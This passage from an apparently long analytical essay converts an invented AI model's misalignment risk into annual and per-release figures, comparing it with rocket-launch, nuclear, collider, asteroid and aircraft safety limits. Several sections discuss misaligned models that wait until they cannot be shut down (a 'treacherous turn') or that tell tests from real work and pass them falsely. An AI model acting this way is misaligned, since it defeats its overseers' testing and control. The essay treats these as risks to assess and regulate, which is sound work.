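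The vehicles and their use also have to stay the same. Bishop and colleagues expect this of a self-driving crane in a factory, but not of consumer cars that get frequent upgrades. For the cars, the calculation would hold only between upgrades, unless the manufacturer could show that a change had not made them less safe. An AI developer that retrains its model has to reconsider *p*, because the old record comes from different weights. If it keeps the weights but gives the model access to a power company's control systems, it can keep *p* but has to reconsider *r*, because a year of answering questions without incident does not show what the model would do with a power grid.

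### Models that wait

All of these calculations assume that a misaligned model acts at a constant rate, but a model that plans ahead may not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned system behaves well until people can no longer easily modify it or shut it down, and then acts. The system's *r* would be close to zero before that point and high after it.

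Manufacturers have programmed products to change their behaviour after a delay. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe how HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them after a software update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect. A reviewer who tested the printer during those months would have seen no sign that it would later reject the cartridges.

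Suppose that the invented model, if misaligned, would cause no incidents in its first year and have a 10% chance of causing the event in its second. A first year without incidents is then certain whether or not the model is misaligned, so it is not evidence either way, and the credence that the model is misaligned stays at 1%. The entire 0.1% risk falls in the second year, which puts that year at 100 times the limit.

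| Behaviour if misaligned | Risk in year 1 | Risk in year 2 | Annual average | Credence after a quiet first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at a steady, low rate (*r* = 0.053) | 0.051% | 0.049% | 0.05% | 0.95% |
| Acts quickly (*r* = 2) | 0.86% | 0.12% | 0.49% | 0.14% |
| Waits a year, then has a 10% chance of acting | 0% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 1.00% |

An assessor will not usually know which row applies. Suppose the 1% credence is split equally between misaligned models that would act quickly and those that would wait. After a quiet year, the credence in a model that would act quickly falls from 0.5% to 0.07%, while the credence in one that would wait is still 0.5%. Most of the remaining 0.57% is therefore misalignment that a quiet year cannot detect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches a similar result for the protection software of a nuclear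 reactor. A long run of successes makes it more likely that the software has no faults, but also that all its outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that one success guarantees the rest.

Tests before release have the same weakness. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If misaligned, it writes deliberately insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But this calculation treats the assistant's behaviour as fixed. If a misaligned assistant can distinguish a test from real work, it can write secure code in all 1,000 tests, and the odds remain even.

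Some misaligned models might behave well at first without intending to hide anything. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), some worrying behaviour may emerge only when a model meets conditions unlike those in its training. The first year of service may not include such conditions, particularly if the developer starts with cautious customers and routine work.

Each month of service without incident is some evidence against misalignment, because a misaligned model that was impatient or bad at hiding its aims might have revealed itself by then. An assessor can give credit for this, but the amount should depend on an explicit assumption about how a misaligned model would behave. If the model might be capable of waiting, the default should be little or no credit. Bridge engineers are stricter: according to de Vries and colleagues, engineers reassessing an old concrete bridge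 that has not deteriorated normally ignore the years it has already survived and treat it as if it were new.

### Several releases at once

Developers usually release more than one model. Suppose the invented developer releases three models a year and keeps each in service for two years. Once this schedule is established, six models are in service at any time. Suppose also that each has the same 1% credence of misalignment and, if misaligned, the same 10% chance of causing the event.

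Each release adds 0.001 to the expected number of events, so three releases a year produce an average of 3 × 10⁻³ events per year. If the limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to the developer as a whole, this average exceeds it by a factor of 300. The average is the same whether or not the models' dispositions are related, because expected numbers add up in either case.

The chance of at least one event does depend on it. There are 30 releases in ten years. If training settles each model's disposition independently, the chance that at least one of them causes the event is

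1 − 0.999³⁰ = 3.0%

Now suppose that the developer's training method either gives every model the bad disposition or gives it to none, with a 1% credence that it gives it to all. With 99% probability, all 30 models are sound and nothing happens. With 1% probability, all 30 are misaligned, and each has a 10% chance of causing the event. The chance of at least one event is then

0.01 × (1 − 0.9³⁰) = 0.96%

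It cannot exceed 1%, because the developer has in effect made a single draw.

A shared disposition produces the same average number of disasters as independent dispositions, but the chance of any disaster in a decade is only a third as high because the disasters cluster. Decades with any disaster are rarer under a shared disposition but contain about three on average, whereas under independent dispositions they almost always contain just one.

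| Over ten years | Independent dispositions | Wholly shared disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of events per year | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Chance of at least one event | 3.0% | 0.96% |
| Average number of events, if there are any | About 1 | About 3 |
| Credence that the next model is misaligned, after ten quiet years | 1% | 0.04% |

The last row assumes that misaligned models act at a steady rate. Ten years without an incident are evidence about the next model only if models' dispositions are shared rather than independent, in which case the earlier models have in effect been testing the same training method. To use this argument to claim a lower credence that its next release is misaligned, a developer would have to show that the new model shares its predecessors' disposition, even though it was probably trained differently and is more capable. The argument also fails if misaligned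 models wait before acting.

The two averages are equal only if nobody reacts to the first disaster. If the developer withdrew all its models after one event and released no more, the average with a shared disposition would fall to about 0.001 per year, since there would be no later events. With independent dispositions, the average would hardly change. An assessor should be cautious about relying on this reduction, because several misaligned models might act within days of each other, before anyone had found the cause. They might also act together, which could cause one much larger event that would belong elsewhere on the F-N curve.

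In practice, models' dispositions are probably partly shared, because developers reuse data and methods from one model to the next but also change them. If half of the 1% probability came from a flaw common to all the models and half from flaws specific to each, the chance of at least one event in ten years would be about 2%. Without evidence about how much the models have in common, reporting the range from 1% to 3% is more honest than choosing a single figure within it.

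The pace of releases can also affect the annual figure, depending on when the harm occurs. In Gan's model, slower development adds months of state risk but leaves the step risk of a given advance unchanged. If the invented developer switched to six releases a year, each in service for one year, it would still have six models in service. The average stays at about 0.003 events per year if misaligned models act at a steady rate. But if 88% of each model's 0.1% risk falls in its first year, as it would with *r* = 2, the average rises to about 0.005, because the developer goes through the dangerous early period twice as often.

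### Which figures to report

A regulator who is given only the annual average of 0.05% can't work out which year is the dangerous one or what the developer's total risk is. For most purposes, it is enough to report the average, the risk in the dangerous year and the total, each with its assumptions.

| Figure | Invented example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Per-deployment probability | 0.1% | Two years of service |
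| Probability in the worst year | 0.051% if the danger is steady, up to 0.1% if it is not | How a misaligned model would time its actions |
| Total across releases | 0.003 events per year, and a 1% to 3% chance of at least one in ten years | Three similar releases a year, and how far they share a disposition |

The per-deployment probability is the right figure for deciding whether to release this model. It doesn't depend on an assumption about which year the harm would occur, so it is also the easiest starting point for anyone redoing the conversion.

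For a limit that applies to one model, the assessor should use the probability in the worst year. With good evidence that the danger is steady, that probability is 0.051%, which is 51 times the limit. Without such evidence, the assessor should assume that the whole 0.1% could fall in one year, which is 100 times the limit. The probability in any single year can't exceed the probability for the whole deployment, so this assumption can't understate the worst year unless the 0.1% is itself too low.

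If the limit covers everything the developer does, the relevant figure is the total across releases. The AI Futures Project has proposed such a limit, which Gan reports would cap the existential risk from each leading AI company at, for example, 1% per month, with outside assessors judging compliance. A company at that cap for a year would have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The invented developer's 0.3% per year would fall well within the cap even if the event killed everyone, yet it is 300 times what the British criteria allow for 1,000 deaths.

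## Using limits made for single events instead

An assessor can avoid the problem of timing by comparing the 0.1% directly with a per-event limit, which caps the risk of one launch, experiment or release rather than the risk per year. But a per-event limit does not control how many events there are.

### A limit for every rocket launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches in the United States, and since March 2026 it has done so entirely under one rule, Part 450 (FAA, 2026). *Safety criteria*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), limits the expected number of public casualties from one launch to 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and any individual's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million. A casualty is a death or a serious injury. To find the expected number, an operator multiplies the probability of each possible accident by the number of casualties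 it would cause and adds up the results. For an orbital launch, the calculation covers the flight from liftoff to orbit.

A similar rule for AI could limit the expected deaths from one release, counted from the developer's first internal use of the model until it withdraws the last copy. The hypothetical model has one expected death per release, which is 10,000 times the launch limit. The limit on individual risk would make no difference, for the same reason that the British limit makes none.

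The launch limit covers much less activity than HSE's annual limit in Britain, so the factor of 10,000 under the first is not directly comparable with the factor of 50 under the second. HSE's limit allows a plant 0.01 expected deaths per year. A spaceport that made 100 launches a year, each exactly at the launch limit, would also have 0.01 expected casualties per year. A regulator who applied the launch limit to AI would be holding two years of worldwide service to a limit meant for a few minutes of rocket flight.

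Part 450 also requires protection against rare accidents that would hurt many people. One way to comply is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, assuming that the failure has happened. For the invented model, this test would leave out the 1% credence. If the model is misaligned, it has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people, or 100 expected deaths, which is 100,000 times the limit for rockets.

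An operator whose vehicle fails that test can instead install a system that aborts the flight, or demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough. For AI, the equivalent of an abort system would be a way to shut the model down before it did serious harm. SpARC, a committee that advised the FAA on its launch rules, complains that neither alternative works for spacecraft returning from orbit. Blowing up a returning capsule would scatter the debris that the rule is meant to prevent, and the FAA's guidance uses a reliability standard of no failures in 87,000 flights, when the agency had licensed only 54 reentries. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be in a similar position, since it could not recall the weights and would have no long track record.

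### What happens when launches multiply

The limits in Part 450 apply to each launch, so the total risk can grow with the number of launches. Walsh reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that the FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and expects up to 507 a year by 2036. If every operation used its full allowance, the expected number of casualties would rise from about 0.02 to 0.05 a year, or from one every 50 years to one every 20. The limit on individual risk is also per launch, so someone living beside a spaceport with 100 launches a year could face an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the boundary of the unacceptable region in Britain.

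These totals are still low because there are few launches and the allowance for each is small. The FAA raised the collective limit the last time it changed it. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) explains that the old limit was 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. The US Air Force had made over 5,000 launches under a limit of 30 in a million and concluded that it could safely allow 100 in a million for all three combined. The FAA adopted the same total but stated it to one significant figure because the estimates are too uncertain to justify more. A launch with an estimated 149 casualties per million therefore passes, because 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000.

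The FAA refused to relax the individual limit. No member of the public had been hurt, but there had been at most a few thousand launches, and a risk of one in a million per launch would probably have produced the same clean record. AI developers who cite an uneventful year have the same problem, since the year could also have been uneventful if the risk were higher.

SpARC reports that the FAA also suggested an annual risk "budget" for the whole industry, which would have controlled the total risk directly. Each mission would have had a limit that depended on what the vehicle could carry. Some members were intrigued, but the committee could not agree unanimously on any approach. It encouraged the FAA to consider whether the existing limits could be loosened.

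A budget of this kind could work for AI if a regulator knew how many models would be released. Suppose it allowed the whole industry a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a disaster with 1,000 deaths and expected 40 releases a year. Each release could then have at most a 1 in 4 million chance of causing one. Nobody would need to know how long any model stayed in service, but the regulator would have to tighten the limit whenever the number of releases grew.

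A regulator would also have to decide what counts as one release. Since 2016 the FAA has given launch and reentry separate risk allowances, so an orbital mission that returns to Earth can use two. A suborbital flight gets only one, because after launch the vehicle has to come down and nobody makes a further decision. The same principle would suit AI. A preview and a full release could have separate allowances if the developer checked the model in between and could still withdraw it, but not if the preview made the full release inevitable. Without such a rule, a developer could multiply its allowance by releasing the model in stages.

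### The collider and 120 expected deaths

A per-event limit seems natural for an experiment that might destroy the Earth, because counting later events is pointless. Physicists came close to setting one in 1999, when the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle of strange matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this was almost certainly impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon, and that stars explode less often than they would if strangelets were destroying them.

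Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae to calculate that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon to derive several bounds, the weakest of which was initially about 1 in 10,000. They said even this bound left "a comfortable margin of error".

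Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that neither group had asked how small the risk of such a disaster should be. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing the 6 billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths. The weakest bound in Busza and colleagues' revised paper, 10⁻⁵, gives 60,000 expected deaths.

These figures are upper bounds on the expected deaths, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argues that when someone offers such a bound as sufficient reassurance, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly at the bound. He thought it clear that the collider would never have received political approval if it were certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the limit below about ten deaths.

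Kent agrees that a tiny chance of killing everyone is different from a certainty of killing 120 people, but argues that it is at least as bad. He makes the standard assumptions that people are averse to risk and that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. Under those assumptions, multiplying probability by deaths gives a minimum for how bad a gamble is, and using it only as a minimum is consistent with Kaplan and Garrick's objection to the same multiplication. Kent thinks the expected deaths should be well below one for a risk to be negligible, which for 6 billion people means a probability well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

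This test needs no conversion to years, because the expected deaths cover the collider's whole life. A regulator could easily apply it to a model release by asking whether it would approve the release if it were certain to kill exactly the expected number of people. For the invented model that number is one, so the risk is not negligible. A regulator might still accept it for a large enough benefit, as regulators do when they approve bridges and tunnels whose construction will probably kill a builder.

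#### A limit from ordinary risk policy

Kent also derives a much lower, annual limit. Britain's radiation protection board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it was below 1 in a million per year. Kent assumes that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five people. Scaling that limit from five deaths to 6 billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for killing everyone.

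Kent then counts future generations. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, then 10¹⁷ people would never live if the Earth were destroyed now. Counting them lowers the limit by a factor of 10 million, to 10⁻²² per year. Kent calls this step controversial, partly because it is unclear who is harmed when people never come to exist.

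The collider bounds cover a ten-year run and these limits are annual, so the bounds must be divided by ten to compare them. The bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ averages 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, two million times the less strict limit. Kent also found an error in how the physicists extended their bound to a longer period. Dar and colleagues had written that it made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and a risk of 1 in 50 million per run would make the destruction of the Earth more likely than not.

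The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ depends heavily on the figures Kent started from. His waste-site figures allow about 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year, while HSE's criterion for major industrial sites allows 0.01, or 2,000 times as many. Both are established British policy. Scaled to 1,000 deaths, Kent's method would limit the invented event to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The model's risk would be 100,000 times that limit, compared with 50 times the limit under HSE's criterion. His argument from 120 deaths is stronger because it requires only a judgement about deaths that are certain to happen, which most people can make without choosing between regulators.

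#### The replies

Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them. Their revised paper did not try to decide what risk was acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments, which they thought sufficient on their own. Kent accepted this as a scientific response, but he was troubled that the US government had approved the collider partly because of the original version and that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked it to reconsider. The head of the panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

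Kent answers several other objections, including that he ignores the benefits of research. He replies that the judgement about 120 deaths already includes them, since people would refuse to run the collider if it meant 120 deaths, even though they value physics. He concedes that a full comparison of costs and benefits might justify a looser limit than 10⁻¹⁵, but says the physicists would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking, whereas they had called it negligible.

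Another objection is that such strict limits would stop many ordinary activities. Kent wanted to see specific examples before worrying about this, and thought that more theoretical work and cautious early experiments could have lowered the collider bounds considerably. That reply is less helpful for AI, because the collider's critics had billions of years of evidence from the Moon, and there is no comparable natural evidence for a newly trained model.

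### Comparing one asteroid with the background

Some people involved in collider policy suggested a simpler criterion, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Astronomers already had a reason to compare a single threat with the natural background, because they were finding many objects with a slight chance of hitting the Earth and had to decide which deserved attention. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) proposed the method now known as the Palermo scale.

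The formula, as given in *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, is

PS = log₁₀ [P / (f × T)]

where P is the probability that the object hits the Earth, T is the number of years until it would do so, and f is the background frequency, the average number of impacts per year with at least as much energy. For an energy of E megatons of TNT, f is 0.03 × E^(−0.8). A value of 0 means that the object is as likely to hit as a random impactor of that size or larger is in the meantime. A value of −2 means that it is a hundredth as likely, and +2 that it is a hundred times as likely. Values below −2 have no likely consequences, those between −2 and 0 deserve careful monitoring, and positive ones generally justify some concern.

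Asteroid 2024 YR4 came close to zero on the Palermo scale. In February 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 peaked at 3.1%. For an energy of about 8 megatons, the background frequency f is 0.0057 per year, or one impact in about 176 years, which gives a background probability of 4.4% over the 7.8 years that remained. The ratio of the two probabilities was therefore about 0.7, and the Palermo value about −0.2. Within a week, new observations had reduced the estimated probability to less than 1 in 10,000 and the Palermo value to below −2.

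Like the 1% credence in misalignment, the 3.1% was a degree of belief about something already settled, but astronomers needed only a few more nights of observation to learn the answer.

The Palermo scale also uses years, although it rates single events. Dividing P by f × T is the same as dividing the annual average, P / T, by f. The invented model's annual average is 5 × 10⁻⁴. The asteroid formula gives the same annual frequency for impacts of about 170 megatons or more, around 20 times the energy of 2024 YR4, so comparing the model with those impacts would give a Palermo value of 0.

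Asteroid impacts are a strange comparison for software, however, and other causes kill 1,000 people far more often. In 2023, earthquakes in Turkey and Morocco and a flood in Libya each did so. If the background frequency is roughly one such disaster a year, the model's ratio is 0.001 / (1 × 2), or 0.0005, and its Palermo value is −3.3, a score at which astronomers would ignore an asteroid. Industrial accidents on this scale, such as the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, are much rarer. If they happen once in 20 years, the value rises to −2. If only earlier disasters caused by misaligned AI count, the background frequency is zero and the ratio is undefined.

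| Background used for comparison | Frequency per year | Palermo value of the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts of 170 megatons or more | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Industrial accidents with 1,000 deaths (illustrative) | 0.05 | −2 |
| All disasters with 1,000 deaths (illustrative) | 1 | −3.3 |
| Disasters caused by misaligned AI | 0 so far | Undefined |

Chesley and colleagues measured each object against the long-term average for all impacts, because a baseline that counted only undiscovered asteroids would shrink as astronomers found more of them. An AI regulator should likewise leave other AI models out of the baseline, because including them would make it rise over time and weaken limits on marginal risk.

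#### Is matching the background good enough?

Astronomers use the Palermo scale to decide where to point their telescopes. Chesley and colleagues did not propose it for deciding which risks to accept. A developer chooses whether to release a model, whereas nobody chooses whether an asteroid exists. If any risk no worse than the background were acceptable, and the background were one disaster a year, the hypothetical developer could release a model that was certain to kill 1,000 people within two years, because the background would produce two such disasters in that time.

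Kent makes the same point with an imaginary industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk. The industry could not excuse these deaths by saying that everyone dies eventually and that its victims are a tiny share of all deaths. He also notes that people may be able to deflect asteroids, so the natural risk may be avoidable and is not necessarily acceptable. He puts the natural risk of extinction at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. The asteroid test would therefore permit a risk one million to ten million times his limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

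Kent admits that many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable, and the background matters for some decisions. If earthquakes kill far more people than a technology does, a government may save more lives by spending its next safety budget on strengthening buildings. A technology that reduces the background can also earn some credit for doing so. For example, an AI model that improved flood warnings might prevent more deaths than it was expected to cause. But the developer would have to demonstrate that benefit, and a high background frequency alone does not demonstrate it.

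### Capping the hidden failure separately

Aircraft regulators have a rule about latent failures, which nobody detects when they happen, that is directly relevant to the 1% credence. Suppose a backup valve jams without triggering a warning. The aircraft flies normally, but it crashes if the main valve then fails too. A misaligned disposition resembles the jammed backup because it causes no harm until an opportunity arises.

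US regulators expect each catastrophic combination of failures to have a probability of around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. In the past, a designer could meet this limit on average with a backup valve that had a 1 in 10 chance of being jammed, if the main valve failed only once in 100 million hours. One aircraft in ten would then be a single failure away from disaster. The average would not show this, just as the invented model's 0.1% does not show its two possible levels of risk.

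The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) closed this gap for large passenger aircraft. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show three things:

- Adding further protection, such as a sensor that would reveal the hidden failure, is impractical.
- If a hidden failure has occurred, the chance that a further failure causes the catastrophe is "remote".
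- The probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* defines "remote" as about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The overall target of 10⁻⁹ still applies, so a design cannot use both allowances in full. If the hidden failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second failure can occur at most about once in a million hours. If the second failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the hidden failure's probability can be at most 1 in 10,000.

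The FAA originally proposed the 1 in 1,000 figure for nearly all significant hidden failures. The electronics maker Garmin objected that it would apply even where three, four or five things had to go wrong before an accident. The FAA then moved the general version into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply. The figure remains mandatory only for an aircraft that is one failure away from catastrophe.

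#### A similar rule for a model

A comparable rule for AI would limit the credence in misalignment, the chance of harm from a misaligned model, and the product of the two. Suppose a regulator borrowed 1 in 1,000 for the credence and chose 5%, an illustrative figure, for the chance of harm. To match the British limit, it would cap the product at 0.002% over two years. The FAA's hourly figure would not transfer well, because an hour in which a model serves millions of people is unlike an hour of one flight.

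| Credence in misalignment | Chance of harm if misaligned | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | Fails all three limits |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.002% | Fails the limit on credence |
| 0.02% | 10% | 0.002% | Fails the limit on harm |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% | Passes |

The second row shows what the cap on credence adds. Without it, a developer could meet the overall limit by restricting what the model can reach, yet still release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of being misaligned. If the restrictions were weaker than the developer thought, little else would protect the public. In the third row, the developer instead relies almost entirely on its belief that the model is aligned.

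A hidden failure is much harder to measure in a model than in an aircraft component. An aircraft engineer multiplies the component's failure rate by the time between inspections. If a valve jams once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the probability that it is jammed is at most 1 in 1,000, and each inspection restarts the count. A model's disposition does not wear out, and no inspection reliably reveals it. If a misaligned model passes each test 80% of the time, an assessor would need 11 independent passes to lower the credence that the model is misaligned from 1% to below 0.1%. A regulator that demanded a figure this low might be given one that the evidence does not support. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against rules that call for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

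Other parts of the aircraft rules depend less on the estimate. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA will very rarely accept the argument that a failure is too improbable to matter. For AI, this would mean that a misaligned disposition must never be enough on its own to cause the disaster. For instance, a developer could not connect the model to a power grid without an independent safeguard that would also have to fail.

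The FAA also tells manufacturers to assume that a flight control has jammed, and then to show that any further failures that would prevent a safe landing have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Under that standard, an assessor would assume that the invented model is misaligned and consider only its 10% chance of then causing the event, which is 100 times the limit.

Finally, a manufacturer need not eliminate or minimise a hidden failure if the system would meet the ordinary safety limits with that failure already present. A developer that did not trust its own 1% estimate could do the same by showing that even a misaligned model would have at most a 0.002% chance of causing the event in two years. It would have to make a misaligned model 5,000 times less dangerous than the one in the example, but would no longer need to estimate how likely misalignment is.

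## Comparing an uncertain figure with a fixed limit

So far the invented model has had a single 1% probability of misalignment, but real assessors would probably disagree about the figure. Suppose three assessors put that probability at 0.01%, 1% and 10%, and the regulator has no reason to trust one more than another. The limit is still 1 in 100,000 per year, so the regulator needs one answer from estimates that differ by up to a factor of 1,000.

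### Which average to use

The mean of the three credences is 3.7%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 0.5%. The table converts each to an annual average and compares it with the limit, using both the example's 10% chance of harm and the 0.2% chance at which a model with a 1% credence would exactly meet the limit.

| Figure used | Credence | Multiple of the limit, 10% chance of harm | Multiple of the limit, 0.2% chance of harm |
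|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean | 0.46% | 23 | 0.46 |
| Median | 1% | 50 | 1 |
| Mean | 3.7% | 184 | 3.7 |
| Highest | 10% | 500 | 10 |

With a 10% chance of harm, the model fails on every average, and only the most optimistic assessor would pass it. With a 0.2% chance, it passes on the geometric mean, just passes on the median and fails on the arithmetic mean.

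If the regulator thinks each of the three assessors has a one-third chance of having reasoned correctly, its own probability should be the mean of their figures. If there were 300 models, with 100 matching each assessor's description, about 11 would be misaligned, or 3.7%. The mean also suits an annual frequency, which is an expected number of events, because only the mean preserves expected numbers.

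However, the highest estimate accounts for 91% of this mean. If the third assessor had said 30% instead of 10%, the mean would have been 10.3%, while the median would have stayed at 1%. The median is therefore useful if the regulator suspects that an extreme figure is a mistake, but it also gives little weight to an extreme figure that is well founded.

The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by large factors, because an estimate ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.48%. If all three assessors see a new test result and agree on its strength, this method also gives the same combined figure whether they update before or after combining. But one very low estimate can sharply reduce either mean. If the first assessor had said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.1%, and an assessor who said zero would have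 made it zero. A safety regulator should not let one overconfident assessor lower the combined figure that much.

The mean is therefore the right figure to compare with a limit on expected events, provided the regulator also sees the three estimates behind it.

A regulator could instead require 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, by comparing the limit with the 95th percentile. This test can be less strict than using the mean when the uncertainty is very wide. Suppose the uncertainty about an annual frequency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation is a factor of 10, the mean is 14 times the median and the 95th percentile is 44 times the median. If it is a factor of 30, the mean is about 325 times the median and the 95th percentile about 270 times. A developer could then meet the 95% test even though the expected number of events per year was over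 the limit.

The gap between the mean and the median may also widen as models improve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared human experts' estimates of the risk from ransomware at three levels of AI capability. The experts' estimates stretched further towards extreme values at higher levels of capability, since nobody had yet observed the most capable systems. Estimates from experts simulated by language models didn't show this pattern, so a developer that replaced its human panel with simulated experts might miss much of the uncertainty.

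### What regulators mean by a best estimate

ONR wants operators to compare a best estimate with ONR's limits. Its *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024) defines best-estimate analysis as the most realistic description that the model and the analysts' knowledge allow, with no deliberate bias. Best-estimate data should reflect the true frequency of an event, with some caution where uncertainty is high, "to avoid unjustifiable optimism". These definitions do not specify a mean or a median, but the warning about optimism is a reason against using the two lower averages.

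ONR's *Glossary of terms* defines a conservative estimate as one expected to lie on the safe side of the best estimate, by a margin that reflects the uncertainty and the importance of the result. In the example, 10% would be conservative. The 3.7% is the average of the three assessors' figures, though a developer might describe it as pessimistic because two of the three were lower.

Conservative estimates can mislead too. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) warns that overly cautious assumptions about severe accidents can make it seem that no further safety measure is worth taking. Likewise, an assessor who assumed that a misaligned model would defeat every safeguard would conclude that safeguards were a waste of money. Caution also compounds, so an assessor who multiplies four quantities and triples each to be safe gets a result 81 times the best estimate.

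But a best estimate can miss what ONR calls a cliff edge, where a small change in an assumption makes the outcome much worse. For an AI model, one such assumption is that the model cannot tell a test from real use. If it can, most of the evidence from testing may become invalid at once. ONR's remedy is to repeat the analysis with different assumptions, which would show the regulator how much the 1% figure depends on this assumption.

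### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a mean of several estimates doesn't account for errors that all the assessors share. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a model, about the model itself and about what the analysts left out. ONR tells its inspectors that the spread software calculates from uncertain component failure rates covers only part of the total uncertainty.

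Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters most for very low estimates. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 10⁻⁵ per year, exactly at the British limit. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in its argument, and that the risk is 10⁻³ per year if there is one. The total is

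10⁻⁵ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

or twice the limit. The table keeps the same assumptions about flaws and varies the developer's figure.

| Developer's figure, per year | Figure after allowing for a flaw, per year |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The possible flaw uses up the entire limit by itself, so even a calculated risk of zero would only just comply.

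#### How often arguments fail

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers, which suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

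Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in calculation, in the model of a particular situation and in the theory behind that model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation mistake, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete. He estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. In a safety case for an AI model, a similar mistake in theory might be a false belief about how training shapes a model's aims.

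Five years after the Brookhaven collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below 10⁻¹² per year. A flawed safety argument does not always mean that the activity is dangerous, so the formula needs a separate probability of disaster if the argument fails.

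The hardest term to estimate is the probability that the model is misaligned if the argument for its safety is flawed. A reasonable starting point is the assessor's credence before hearing the argument. Suppose a developer argues that new tests have lowered the credence in misalignment from 1% to 0.02%, the level that meets the limit. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and the credence would then still be 1%, the overall credence is about 0.07%, more than three times what the limit allows.

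Small doubts about each step add up in a long argument. If a safety case needs 20 independent steps and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them hold is about 82%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers how to combine confidence in each part of a safety case into confidence in its main claim.

#### Objections to the correction

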